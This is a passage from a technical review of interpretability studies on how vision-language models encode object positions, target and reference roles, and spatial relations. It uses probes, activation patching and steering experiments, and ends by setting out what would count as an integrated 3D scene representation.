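The researchers also reversed the language model's position numbers without changing the encoder. Among questions that a model answered correctly for both the photograph and its flip, this changed at most 2.8% of the answers. Reversing the order of the tokens changed 2.0% of answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B. The test of the position numbers is weak in Qwen2.5-VL, because reversing them changes the rotary angles by no more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B the angles change by 0.32 radians on average,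 and the answers still hardly changed.

With only two options, any damage that changes a correct answer looks like a reversal, so the researchers added controls after the main runs. Random shuffles of the encoder's column numbers also flipped many answers, but shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects flipped answers 19 to 31 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it. Shifting the columns by half the width flipped 77.6–84.0% of the answers. This shift swaps the two halves of the picture and so reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the midline, which makes the high flip rate less of a problem than it appears.

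Kamath and colleagues' What'sUp photographs allow a stricter test, because a model whose answer is disrupted can also say "on" or "under" instead of naming the opposite side. Mirroring the position code moved 72.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to the opposite side, 90.6% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 94.9% of InternVL3-2B's. The position code therefore determines the direction of most left–right answers, although some of the flips on CV-Bench occur because the intervention disrupts the answer.

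Removing the encoder's column code lowered left–right accuracy to between 48.0% and 50.1%, which is chance, but changed up–down accuracy by at most 5.6 points, so these models need the code to tell left from right. The evidence for the vertical direction is weaker. Mirroring the row code changed only about 51–70% of up–down answers on CV-Bench, and the low end is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

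In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rotary code affects the answer mainly through four of the encoder's 32 layers, which let every patch attend to every other patch. The other 28 limit attention to small windows. Mirroring the code in those four layers flipped 95.4% of the answers, the same as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the last layer alone flipped 72.5%, while mirroring it in all 28 windowed layers flipped only 6.7%. Because the code is applied again in every layer, these results don't show where the encoder first represents left and right.

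### Strips of position information in the background

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, which first appeared as *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, finds information about an object's position in visual tokens across a much wider area than the object itself. Its simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The researchers trained a linear probe on the tokens that cover the squares to predict whether a square is the left, middle or right one. When they applied the probe to the rest of the picture, background tokens above and below the left square also came out as "left", so the predictions formed vertical strips.

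The strips probably come from how the encoder codes position. Gemma-3-4B's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch at the start, and the strips are present before the first attention layer. On background tokens in a square's column, the probe gives the matching label an average probability of 0.90, versus 0.20 elsewhere. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder has only a rotary position code. Its probe starts at chance, and the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

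A strip could just be a column number that all the tokens in the column share. To test whether the encoder also represents the order of the objects, the researchers used two layouts in which the rightmost square of one is in the same place as the leftmost square of the other. A probe trained on both layouts labelled this square correctly in each, which it couldn't have done from the column number alone. But a probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, with 10% accuracy or less in Gemma. The visual tokens therefore contain both an object's place in the picture and its place relative to the other objects.

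To test whether the model uses the strips, the researchers swapped position information while keeping the colours fixed. For example, one picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and a second shows them in reverse order. The researchers replaced the red square's tokens in the first picture with the red square's tokens from the second, and did the same for blue. The colours in the first picture stay in place, but the red and blue tokens now carry position information from the opposite side. When the researchers copied only the squares, Qwen2-VL-7B's answer didn't reliably change. When they copied the whole strips, it answered "blue" instead of "red". The edit worked on the visual tokens as they entered the language model and at later layers up to about 24 of 28.

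The strip edit replaces both the squares and the background around them, so it shows that the tokens of the square alone do not determine the answer, but not that the background alone would.

### A second source in the language model

The language model can recover some order by itself. The researchers showed this by removing the information about order that the visual tokens carried. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that stood alone in the middle of another picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. The tokens still entered the language model in sequence, so it could tell which square came first.

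Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60% for squares and to 43% for pictures of real objects, where chance is 33%. In Gemma-3-4B it fell from 98% to 57% for squares. The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B dropped to 19% on real objects, below chance, so the backup is unreliable. When Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly, copying just the squares' tokens from another run now changed the answer, but only between about layers 11 and 20. The language model had evidently built its own representation of order at those tokens. That representation encoded almost exclusively the objects' order, not their place in the picture.

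Pixtral-12B is an exception. Exchanging strips changed its answers only at layers 8–17 of the language model, the same layers where the language model's own representation of order appears. The language model therefore seems to determine the order mostly by itself, with limited success, since Pixtral's accuracy on the synthetic tasks was between 55% and 63%. Qwen3-VL-8B also looks unusual, because exchanging the strips has no effect at the input and works only from layer 1 onwards. This is probably because DeepStack delivers more of the encoder's features to those early layers.

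### Amplifying the encoder's signal on COCO photographs

The researchers next tried to repair wrong answers to COCO-Spatial questions. They trained position probes on objects in photographs that the model had answered correctly, and added the probes' directions to all the visual tokens:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \alpha_i\, p_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of visual token $t$, $p_i$ is the probe's direction for position $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a strength between 1 and 15. They counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it under both orderings of the two options, so chance was 25%. In Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, and the edit corrected 54.5% of the failures, compared with 13.1% for random directions. In Gemma-3-4B, accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, and the edit corrected 40.2% of the failures, compared with 9.6% for random directions.

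These figures are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best strength separately for each question. With one strength for all questions, the edit corrected 42.6% of failures in Qwen and 26.8% in Gemma. The figures also assume that correct answers stay correct. When the researchers reran all 440 questions at a strength of 6, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the edit made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong. On seven sets of non-spatial questions, the edit lowered accuracy by at most five points.

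It is also unclear how the edit works. Every visual token receives the same addition, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right doesn't change, and the model gains no new information about where an object is. Perhaps the edit moves the tokens into a range where later layers respond more strongly to position, but the experiment doesn't establish that. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions learned from left and right also corrected 33.3% of the vertical failures, nearly as many as vertical directions did (35.2%). The researchers take this as a sign of a shared code for order, but it may also mean that the edit is less specific than the word "amplify" suggests. The advantage over random directions is good evidence that these directions matter for spatial answers, but weaker evidence that the failures come from a position signal that is too faint.

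### Reading the answer from the words or from the picture

None of this shows whether the last token gets its answer directly from the visual tokens or from question tokens that have already taken information from the picture. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tests which route a model normally uses by making the two routes carry different answers. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-4B on a picture and on a counterpart with a different answer, often its mirror image. They then overwrote the question tokens of the first run with those of the second at every layer, leaving the visual tokens and the last token alone. If the answer changed to the counterpart's, the model was relying on the question tokens.

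| Task | Follows the words, synthetic shapes | Follows the words, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Give the relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Give one object's position in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

For relations, the same experiment at single layers shows when the information moves from the visual tokens to the question tokens. In early layers, replacing the visual tokens changes the answer. At intermediate layers, replacing the question tokens starts to change it, and after that replacing the visual tokens no longer does. This agrees with the finding that mirror swapping at the object words works in a narrow band of middle layers. However, the experiment replaces all the ordinary words of the question together, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from "dog" and "cat". The main findings also held in LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3.5-4B and larger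 versions of Qwen3-VL.

Information about a single object's position takes a different route in photographs than in synthetic pictures, and in photographs it involves the question words. The synthetic pictures for this task contain one shape, whereas photographs usually contain several objects, and the researchers suggest that the model may first have to find the one in the question. This could explain why the words are involved, since they identify the object. The route also depends on the prompt. When the model names an object, the information normally bypasses the question words, but when the prompt listed the possible answers, the question words began to carry much of it.

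A model can also switch routes when an experiment disables the one it normally uses. The swap shows that the model ordinarily relies on the direct route to name objects. Yet when the researchers blocked the last token from attending to the image at every layer, accuracy on naming objects in photographs didn't fall, so the blocking result alone would understate the importance of that route. In another test, they replaced the picture with noise but supplied the question tokens from a run with the real picture. The model still correctly named 81.9% of objects in photographs and 94.9% of relations.

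Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image reduced accuracy more. It fell by 34.9 percentage points, from 85.1%, on relations in photographs, but by only 10.5 points on synthetic shapes. Information about relations therefore normally passes through the question tokens in both kinds of picture, but with simple shapes the model can usually answer without this route. Blocking the last token from attending to the question tokens lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points. The prompt's formatting tokens, which the researchers left unblocked, may have passed the information on, or the model may have gone back to using the direct route.

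### Naming the side without drawing the box

A model can answer "left" without locating an object's edges exactly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested this with 614 What'sUp photographs. They asked models for the relation between two objects and, in a separate prompt, for the coordinates of a box around each. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box met a threshold, and the score averages the results at a lenient, a medium and a strict threshold.

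They then erased the target object by replacing its visual tokens with an average embedding from many unrelated images. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the box score for the target fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but relation accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. When they also erased a margin one token wide around the object, relation accuracy dropped to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when they erased the same number of random tokens.

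The LLaVA-1.5-7B results can't support the same conclusion. The model's accuracy on relations was 24.8% before any edit, which is about chance with four options, so an edit had no above-chance accuracy to reduce. LLaVA-1.5-13B began at 40.2% and offers only slightly better evidence, so the conclusion depends mostly on the Qwen results.

The result there fits well with the strips of position information in the background. The vision encoder had already mixed information between patches before the researchers erased the object, so neighbouring tokens could still show that something was on the left. The position of the other object may help too, since in a photograph of two objects, a chair at the right-hand edge suggests that the other object is to its left. Either way, the model doesn't need an accurate box to answer.

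The model still needs access to the object's region. When Liu and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to that region at every layer, accuracy fell sharply on both tasks, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on relations fell towards chance. Blocking access to these tokens does much more damage than erasing their contents, possibly because erased tokens can still collect information from other visual tokens inside the language model, which the question tokens can then use. Blocking attention cuts off that information too.

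In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe could best recover each visual token's own row and column around layer 10. To find when the answer emerges, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the last token at every layer. The correct relation was near chance in early layers and became readable only after layer 19, so the model represents places well before it represents the answer. But the probe recovers the places of patches, not of the objects in the question, so it gives little evidence about how the model compares them.

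Predicting boxes and judging relations depend on partly different attention heads. Liu and colleagues removed the target from the picture and ranked heads by how much of the correct answer each one restored. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the top ten heads for the two tasks had two in common, and the top fifty had three. With 784 heads in the model, two random sets of fifty would share about three, so the overlap beyond the very top of the lists is no greater than chance. Yet disabling the heads that matter most for boxes also lowered accuracy on relations considerably. The tasks seem to share a few important heads early on and then use different ones.

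### Where the findings fit together

The studies differ in what the model had to produce and in what the researchers edited, as well as in the models.

| Study | Main models | The model has to give | What the researchers edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3-2B | The relation | Position codes, with all pixels fixed |
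| *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen2-VL-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Usually a colour, shape or object | Visual tokens and the last token |
| *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* | Qwen3-VL-4B | An object, relation or position | Groups of tokens; attention between them |
| *Grounding Isn't Knowing* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5 | The relation or a box | Tokens at the object; attention to them |

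The encoder can be the dominant source of spatial information even if relations reach the answer through the question's words. The encoder can put the dog's position into the visual tokens, and that information can then move to the question's word tokens in the middle layers, and from them to the last token.

The two experiments seem to conflict over how late in the model the visual tokens still affect the answer. In the experiment with coloured squares, editing these tokens changed the answer even at layers close to the output, but in the experiment with relations, the same kind of edit stopped working once the text tokens carried the information. The *Pathways* study attributes the difference to the task. The answer to "What is the colour of the square to the left of the green square?" is a colour, which the last token can get from the visual tokens.

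A further experiment in the dual-mechanism study supports this explanation. The researchers replaced Qwen2-VL-7B's last token with one from a run with other colours and another direction. Up to layer 19, this did not change the answer. At layers 20–22, the model named the square in the corresponding place in its own picture, and from layer 23 it named the colour from the other run. The last token therefore holds a place before it holds a colour. Assouel and colleagues' binding heads follow the same order, which means that the colours in the picture have to stay available until the late layers.

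This explanation is incomplete, because a model also has to work out which square is left of the green one, and calling the task recognition doesn't explain where that happens. The comparison also changes the model and the pictures along with the task. It would be a much cleaner test to ask one model for both the colour and the relation in the same pictures, and patch the same tokens each time.

The studies disagree more substantively about what the language model can do without the encoder's help. In the dual-mechanism study, Qwen2-VL-7B still answered 60% of the questions about squares correctly, when chance was 33%. In the position-code study, removing the encoder's column code reduced left–right accuracy to chance. That removal may have been more damaging because the encoder had to process whole photographs with every patch in the same column, while the dual-mechanism study supplied clean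 tokens of single squares. Even in the position-code study, the language models made slight use of token order and position numbers. Reversing both flipped about 30% of the answers to the 40 or so questions per model that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered consistently. The studies agree that this source is weaker than the encoder when the encoder works normally, except perhaps in Pixtral.

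### Oversized embeddings and other reasons for failure

If the encoder supplies position so reliably, it is not obvious why VLMs still get left and right wrong. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, suggested that the visual embeddings are too long. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they measured lengths between 10 and 1,000 for visual tokens, compared with roughly 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. They start from the attention score between a query and a key:

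$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\phi}{\sqrt d}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two after the rotary code has turned them. Long visual embeddings would produce very large scores. Qi and colleagues argue that the model learns to compensate by paying less attention to visual tokens, and that the rotary code then has little influence on what it reads from them.

The formula supports only part of this argument. Length multiplies the whole score, so it enlarges the effect of position as much as the effect of content, and the argument therefore depends on its claim that the model learns to compensate. LLaVA's language model also normalises each vector before it computes queries and keys, which removes most of the difference in length. Long embeddings could still matter because what each layer adds changes a very long embedding little, which would make it hard for the language model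 to add spatial information of its own.

In the main diagnostic experiment, Qi and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens before they entered the language model, and accuracy on CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions barely changed, from 56.6% to 56.3%. A small drop is expected if the position information comes from the encoder, because shuffling doesn't remove what the encoder has already written into each token. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that the model treats the picture as an unordered bag of tokens. The questions may also need little spatial detail, since models retrained with one visual token instead of 576 lost at most 8.5% on the standard benchmarks. According to the position-code study, a later version of Qi and colleagues' work found that shuffling sharply lowers accuracy on synthetic pictures without shortcuts that let a model answer with little spatial detail.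 LLaVA-1.5 may therefore depend on token order more than the Qwen and InternVL models do.

Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with visual embeddings shortened to about the length of text embeddings. Accuracy rose modestly, from 56.6% to 59.3% on their own set of synthetic spatial questions and from 56.6% to 59.9% on CV-Bench. Accuracy on questions about the relative position of colours rose by 5.4 points, but on the same questions about shapes it fell by 1.6 points. Adding features from earlier layers of the vision encoder raised the synthetic score further, to 64.8%, but lowered the CV-Bench score slightly, to 58.7%. Embedding length may contribute to spatial errors, but on the synthetic questions the added features helped about twice as much as shortening the embeddings.

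Other failures happen after the position information has reached the language model. SpatialLadder is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra training on spatial tasks. In the position-code study, SpatialLadder's language model combined with the original vision encoder kept the whole improvement on CV-Bench's relation questions. SpatialLadder's vision encoder combined with the original language model did 4.1 points worse than the original model, although the two parts may have been a poor match. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that training can improve how a language model uses position information without improving the information itself.

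The same researchers swapped the two objects in questions that the models had answered wrongly. This reverses the correct relation, but the models repeated their original answer in 64–93% of cases. They may have failed to find the objects, ignored the second object, or attached the relation to the wrong one. In the dual-mechanism study, Gemma-3-4B sometimes visibly made the last of these mistakes when reasoning step by step. Asked where a bird was relative to a giraffe, it wrote that the giraffe was clearly above the bird and then answered "above".

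## How the model tells the target from the reference

Suppose a photograph shows a dog in column 3 of the image grid and a cat in column 9. The questions "Is the dog left of the cat?" and "Is the cat left of the dog?" involve the same two positions but have opposite answers. Even if a model has copied each animal's position to the right word, it must still determine which animal to locate (the target) and which to measure from (the reference).

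Song, Paperno and Gatt studied how models represent both the positions and the roles. They compared three conditions: a VLM given a picture, the same VLM given a written description of the scene and a blank white image, and the language model the VLM was built from, given only the description. They tested the behaviour of ten VLMs and examined the internals of three of them, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7 billion parameters), InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. Their synthetic scenes have two or three coloured shapes at fixed places on a 3 × 3 grid, and their questions follow templates that cover only left, right, above and below. The findings about internals don't extend to depth or distance, or to models larger than these three.

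### Two ways to reverse the answer

Two simple changes turn a correct "left" into a correct "right". A location swap exchanges the two objects in the scene and keeps the question the same, while a role reversal keeps the scene the same and exchanges the objects in the question. Song and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered both versions correctly.

On What'sUp, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 88.85% on the original questions, 81.03% on role reversals and 78.31% on location swaps. Some drop is expected because the model must get both questions in a pair right. If its errors were scattered at random, it would do so about 79% of the time (0.8885 squared). The drop therefore shows that accuracy on single questions overstates how reliably the model handles a relation, but it isn't evidence of a specific problem with roles.

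Other results do show a model giving the same answer to both questions in a pair. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 70.39% of questions about written What'sUp scenes correctly, but it got both versions of a role reversal right only 42.81% of the time. If its errors were randomly spread across the questions, that figure would be about 50%. In the most extreme case, Vicuna, the language model inside several LLaVA models, answered "left" or "above" almost every time on descriptions of the synthetic scenes, so it scored 50% on accuracy and zero on both paired tests.

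A repeated answer can have several causes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* notes that a model may ignore the reference and answer according to which half of the picture contains the target. If the dog and the cat are both in the left half, it will answer "left" whichever animal the question is about. A model may also favour one word. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B got a left–right question wrong, its answer matched the one it gave for a blank image 93.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% when it was right. The paired tests reveal the inconsistency, but finding the step that causes it requires experiments on the model's internals.

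### From the scene to the object words

Song and colleagues first used activation patching to find which tokens matter at which layers. They took pairs of inputs that the model answered correctly and patched one group of tokens at a time.

For location swaps, the tokens whose replacement changed the answer depended on the layer: scene tokens in the early and middle layers, the object words in the question in the middle layers, and the last token in the late layers. When the scene was a picture, replacing all the visual tokens almost always changed the answer. Replacing only the tokens inside the two objects' boxes was less effective than replacing the whole rows or columns through the objects, which fits the earlier evidence that position information extends into the background. When the scene was a text description, the most effective scene tokens to replace were the objects' names, which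 changed the answer in up to about 95% of cases in the VLMs and 73% in the language models alone.

For role reversals, the scene tokens are identical in both runs, so only later tokens can matter. Replacing the two object words worked well, but in the earliest layers it had to, because they are the only tokens that differ between the two questions and replacing both amounts to asking the other question. The shift to the last token in the late layers, which also occurs for location swaps, is more informative. The order of the stages agrees with the finding in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that information about relations usually reaches the answer through the question's words.

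The researchers then tested whether the scene tokens supply the locations at the object words. They extracted location IDs at the object words, as described earlier, and took the difference between the IDs for "right" and "left" as a horizontal axis $v$. For each question they computed a comparison score,

$$m = \langle \bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{reference}},\; v\rangle$$

where $\bar h$ is the activation at an object word minus the average for that kind of object. The sign of $m$ predicted the correct relation with high accuracy in all three conditions, while axes at right angles to $v$ were close to chance. When the researchers replaced the scene tokens with those from the swapped scene, $m$ at later layers moved towards its value for the swapped scene, and some of the answers reversed. The table gives the percentage of reversed answers, averaged over every layer at which they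 made the replacement.

| Replaced tokens | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visual tokens | 62.9 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| Visual tokens at the two objects and in their rows or columns | 34.0 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Object names in the description, VLM | 17.7 | 24.3 | 13.7 |
| Object names in the description, language model alone | 20.0 | 15.6 | 10.3 |

The averages understate the effect at the best layer because they include late layers, where the question tokens already contain the relevant scene information. The experiment shows that the scene tokens influence both the locations encoded at the object words and the answer, but it doesn't show that they influence the answer through those locations. To test this, researchers could replace the scene tokens while holding the object words' activations fixed and see whether the answer still reverses.

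Steering provides separate evidence for the second half of the route. In the experiment described earlier, Song and colleagues swapped the two objects' location IDs at the object words without changing the scene. The objects keep their roles in the question, so a model that relies on these IDs should now give the opposite answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer changed as expected, at the best layer for each model and condition. It adds results for the language model alone to those for the VLMs.

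| Model | Picture | Description, VLM | Description, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 75.0 | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.8 | 87.0 | 65.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 87.5 | 82.3 | 46.4 |

The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. Because there were only two possible answers, an edit that merely scrambled the activations could reverse about half of the model's answers. The three figures near 50% are therefore convincing only because the controls described earlier reversed far fewer. The figures for pictures are strong evidence even without that comparison.

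### A direction for the two roles

Song and colleagues looked for a code for an object's role by comparing the activation at the object's word when the object was the target and when it was the reference. The scene was the same in both cases, so the object's identity and location should cancel out when one activation is subtracted from the other.

In "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the target (the dog) comes first. If every question had this form, a direction that separates targets from references might only separate the first object mentioned from the second. The researchers therefore added questions of the form "Relative to the cat, is the dog on the left or right?", in which the dog is still the target but comes second.

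Suppose that the activation at an object word is a sum of a part $c$ for the object and its place, a part $r$ for its role and a part $p$ for its order of mention. The difference between target and reference for one object is then

$$\text{target first:}\quad (r_T - r_R) + (p_1 - p_2)$$

$$\text{reference first:}\quad (r_T - r_R) + (p_2 - p_1)$$

The part $c$ has already cancelled, and averaging the two lines also removes the effect of the order of mention, leaving $r_T - r_R$. The researchers averaged this difference over many objects to get the role direction, $d$. The differences for held-out objects pointed in nearly the same direction and kept most of their length when averaged, as expected if the models mark the roles of different objects in the same way.

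The cancellation is exact only if the parts are additive and the order of mention has the same effect in both kinds of question. The direction might also mark grammatical function instead of a role in a spatial comparison, because in both templates the target is the subject of "is" and the reference follows a preposition ("of" or "to"). A question such as "Does the cat have the dog on its left or right?" would help separate these explanations, because its subject is the reference.

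Research on text-only models has varied grammar more widely. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent who acts and who is acted on in sentences about, for example, a doctor and a nurse. They varied the order of mention and the construction, including actives and passives. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe on the last token of the sentence identified the role with 97.5–98.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell below chance on a pair of occupations that the probe had not been fitted to, which they attribute to the probing setup. Their results show that a linear probe can read roles despite changes in grammar, but offer less support for a single role direction that works for every noun.

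### Disrupting and strengthening the roles

Song and colleagues tested the role direction by subtracting it from the target and adding it to the reference:

$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{target}} - \alpha d, \qquad h_{\text{reference}} \leftarrow h_{\text{reference}} + \alpha d$$

They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to the reversed question. In both kinds of question, it reduced that preference more than random vectors of the same length perpendicular to $d$ did, mostly in the early to middle layers. The reduction grew as they raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.5.

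This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the direction alone specifies the roles. Since $d$ is the average difference between a target and a reference, an edit with $\alpha = 1$ should make each object look as if it had the other's role. If $d$ specified the roles completely, most answers should reverse. The researchers report the average change in preference relative to the random vectors, but not how many answers reversed. By comparison, when Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs, almost all the model's answers became wrong.

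The controls could also be stricter. Dawlah and colleagues found that pushing along a fitted role direction changed which person Gemma-3-12B named as the one acting, while a random push had almost no effect. But the fitted direction changed the model's assignment of roles no more than a direction fitted for a person absent from the sentence. This negative result is inconclusive because a separate check that the edits were strong enough failed. It still shows that random vectors can be too weak a control, since a direction may influence answers about roles without altering the roles themselves. Song and colleagues reduce this risk by editing both objects in opposite directions and comparing the correct answer with its reverse. A direction computed from shuffled role labels would be a useful further control.

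They also tried strengthening the roles by adding $d$ to the target and subtracting it from the reference. They computed $d$ and chose the layer and strength on synthetic scenes, then used all three unchanged on subset A of What'sUp. The table shows the percentage of role reversals in which a model answered both questions correctly, before and after steering.

| Model | Picture | Description, VLM | Description, language model alone |
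|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 70.6 → 73.9 | 52.2 → 54.9 | 38.6 → 43.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1 → 96.6 | 78.7 → 80.9 | 46.9 → 50.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1 → 72.3 | 57.8 → 65.7 | 50.0 → 58.8 |

Consistency improved in all nine cases, and in eight the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. On COCO-Spatial it also improved in all nine, by up to 13.2 points, and on left–right questions from GQA, another set of everyday photographs, it improved in seven of nine. Accuracy usually rose too, so part of the gain may come from better answers in general. The gain was more specific to consistency for LLaVA with a description, whose consistency on What'sUp rose by 2.7 points while its accuracy fell by 1.2.

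The direction transfers from coloured shapes to photographs, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the synthetic scenes. But with pictures as input, the gains on What'sUp are at most 3.3 points, and most of the inconsistent answers remain. Either a single push along the direction is a crude way to correct roles, or many of the errors have another cause, such as the model failing to find one of the objects.

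### The comparison the model would have to make

If $x_{\text{dog}}$ and $x_{\text{cat}}$ are the horizontal positions at the two words, the simplest comparison consistent with these results is

$$m = s_{\text{dog}}\,x_{\text{dog}} + s_{\text{cat}}\,x_{\text{cat}}, \qquad s = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for the target} \\ -1 & \text{for the reference}\end{cases}$$

with "left" as the answer when $m$ is negative. For the dog in column 3 and the cat in column 9, "Is the dog left of the cat?" gives $3 - 9 = -6$, so the dog is on the left. "Is the cat left of the dog?" gives $-3 + 9 = 6$, so the cat is on the right. Exchanging either the positions or the roles changes the sign of $m$, and exchanging both restores it. This suggests an experiment that would link the two codes: apply the location edit and the role edit together and check whether the original answer returns. Feng and Steinhardt's double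 edit of binding IDs passed a test of this kind.

The experiments support the individual parts of the formula. The objects' positions can be read at the object words, and editing them changes the answer. A direction associated with the roles also affects the answer. The evidence that the model combines positions and roles as the formula does is much weaker. The comparison score predicts the correct relation, but the researchers did the subtraction themselves and chose which object to subtract from which.

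The formula also multiplies each position by a role, which a model can't do just by adding a role vector to a location vector. Suppose a later step applied the same fixed weights $w$ to both object words and added up the results:

$$w^\top(\text{ID}_{\text{dog}} + r_T) + w^\top(\text{ID}_{\text{cat}} + r_R) = w^\top(\text{ID}_{\text{dog}} + r_R) + w^\top(\text{ID}_{\text{cat}} + r_T)$$

The total is the same whichever animal is the target, so the model would give the same answer to both questions. Attention could avoid this if one head used the role to find the target and copied its position with a positive sign, while another found the reference and copied its position with a negative sign. Nobody has identified such a pair of heads in a VLM.

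In the closest work on individual heads, Liu and colleagues ranked heads by a test that removed the target from the photograph. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most effective heads for relations were around layers 16–20. A head could score well on this test by passing on evidence about the target without comparing it to anything. Repeating the ranking while swapping the target and reference roles would test the comparison more directly, because the picture would stay the same.

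It is also unclear how much the models rely on the reference's position. In a row of three shapes, the leftmost is left of both others and the rightmost is right of both. A model that looked only at the target would have to guess only when the target was in the middle, so it would answer five out of six questions correctly on average. Five of the ten VLMs answered every question about the synthetic pictures correctly, so they must use the reference somehow. But the steering experiment always moves the target and the reference together, and most of its effect could come from moving the target. Moving the reference alone would directly test the minus sign in the formula.

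The patching experiments also used only pairs that the model had answered correctly, so they show how the models reach correct answers. Errors could arise through a different mechanism.

### Similar codes for written scenes

Like location IDs, a role direction also appears when a written description replaces the picture. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports linear codes for object positions in text-only models, and supports this with causal interventions.

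A language model could use word order as a substitute for position, since the first object in a left-to-right list is also the leftmost. Song and colleagues included lists in both directions and labelled each object by its implied position instead of its order of mention. The resulting codes still contain little more than an order along a horizontal or vertical line, which is enough for their questions but much less than the layout of a scene.

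One plausible explanation is that a language model learns to compare places from text, and training on images teaches it to feed visual locations into the same procedure. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that circuit components at the question tokens are largely interchangeable between pictures and text. But Song and colleagues estimated the IDs separately for each condition, so the vectors for "left" in a picture and "left" in a description could point in different directions even though they have similar effects. Researchers could test whether the two kinds of input share one code by using IDs extracted from pictures to steer answers about a description.

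## What would count as an integrated 3D scene representation

The position codes described so far locate objects in the image, which is enough to answer questions about left and right. It is harder to determine whether a VLM also represents the 3D scene, partly because "3D representation" can mean anything from rough information about which object is nearer to a complete layout of the scene. A probe that finds information about which object is nearer does not show that the model represents the complete layout.

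### Four descriptions of the same scene

The simplest description of a photograph of a mug and a bowl on a large table gives each object's position on the image grid. A richer one gives the distance to the visible surface at every point in the picture. Adding the tilt of each surface gives what the neuroscientist David Marr called a 2.5D sketch, so named because it covers only the surfaces that face the viewer. A model might also place whole objects relative to the camera, with the mug 0.3 m to the left and 1.8 m ahead. Or it might use an allocentric layout, which gives positions in a frame fixed to the scene, such as the edges of the table.

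Camera geometry connects the four:

$$(X, Y, Z) = R\,(p - c), \qquad u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the object's position in the allocentric layout, $c$ is the camera's position and $R$ is its orientation. $(X, Y, Z)$ is the object's position relative to the camera, with $Z$ as its depth, and $f$ is the focal length. The photograph gives the object's position in the image, $(u, v)$. To recover $X$, a model also needs the depth, because $X = uZ/f$. To recover $p$, it also needs the camera's position and orientation.

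With a single photograph, the model can use the camera as its reference frame, so camera-relative positions and an allocentric layout contain the same information. Distinguishing them requires a second viewpoint, real or imagined. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, uses a similar criterion. It classifies a question about the compass direction from the living room to the kitchen as allocentric, but not a question about whether the kitchen is on your left, because that answer changes when you turn around.

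### A lamp, a table and a hidden mug

An object's position on the image grid is a poor guide to its depth when the object doesn't stand on the floor. Suppose a level camera is 1.6 m above the floor. A floor point at depth $Z$ appears $1.6f/Z$ below the horizon, so nearer objects on the floor appear lower in the picture. But a lamp hanging 2 m above the floor and 2 m from the camera appears above the horizon. It is higher in the picture than the foot of a sofa 4 m away, even though it is nearer. The other three descriptions give the lamp's depth correctly.

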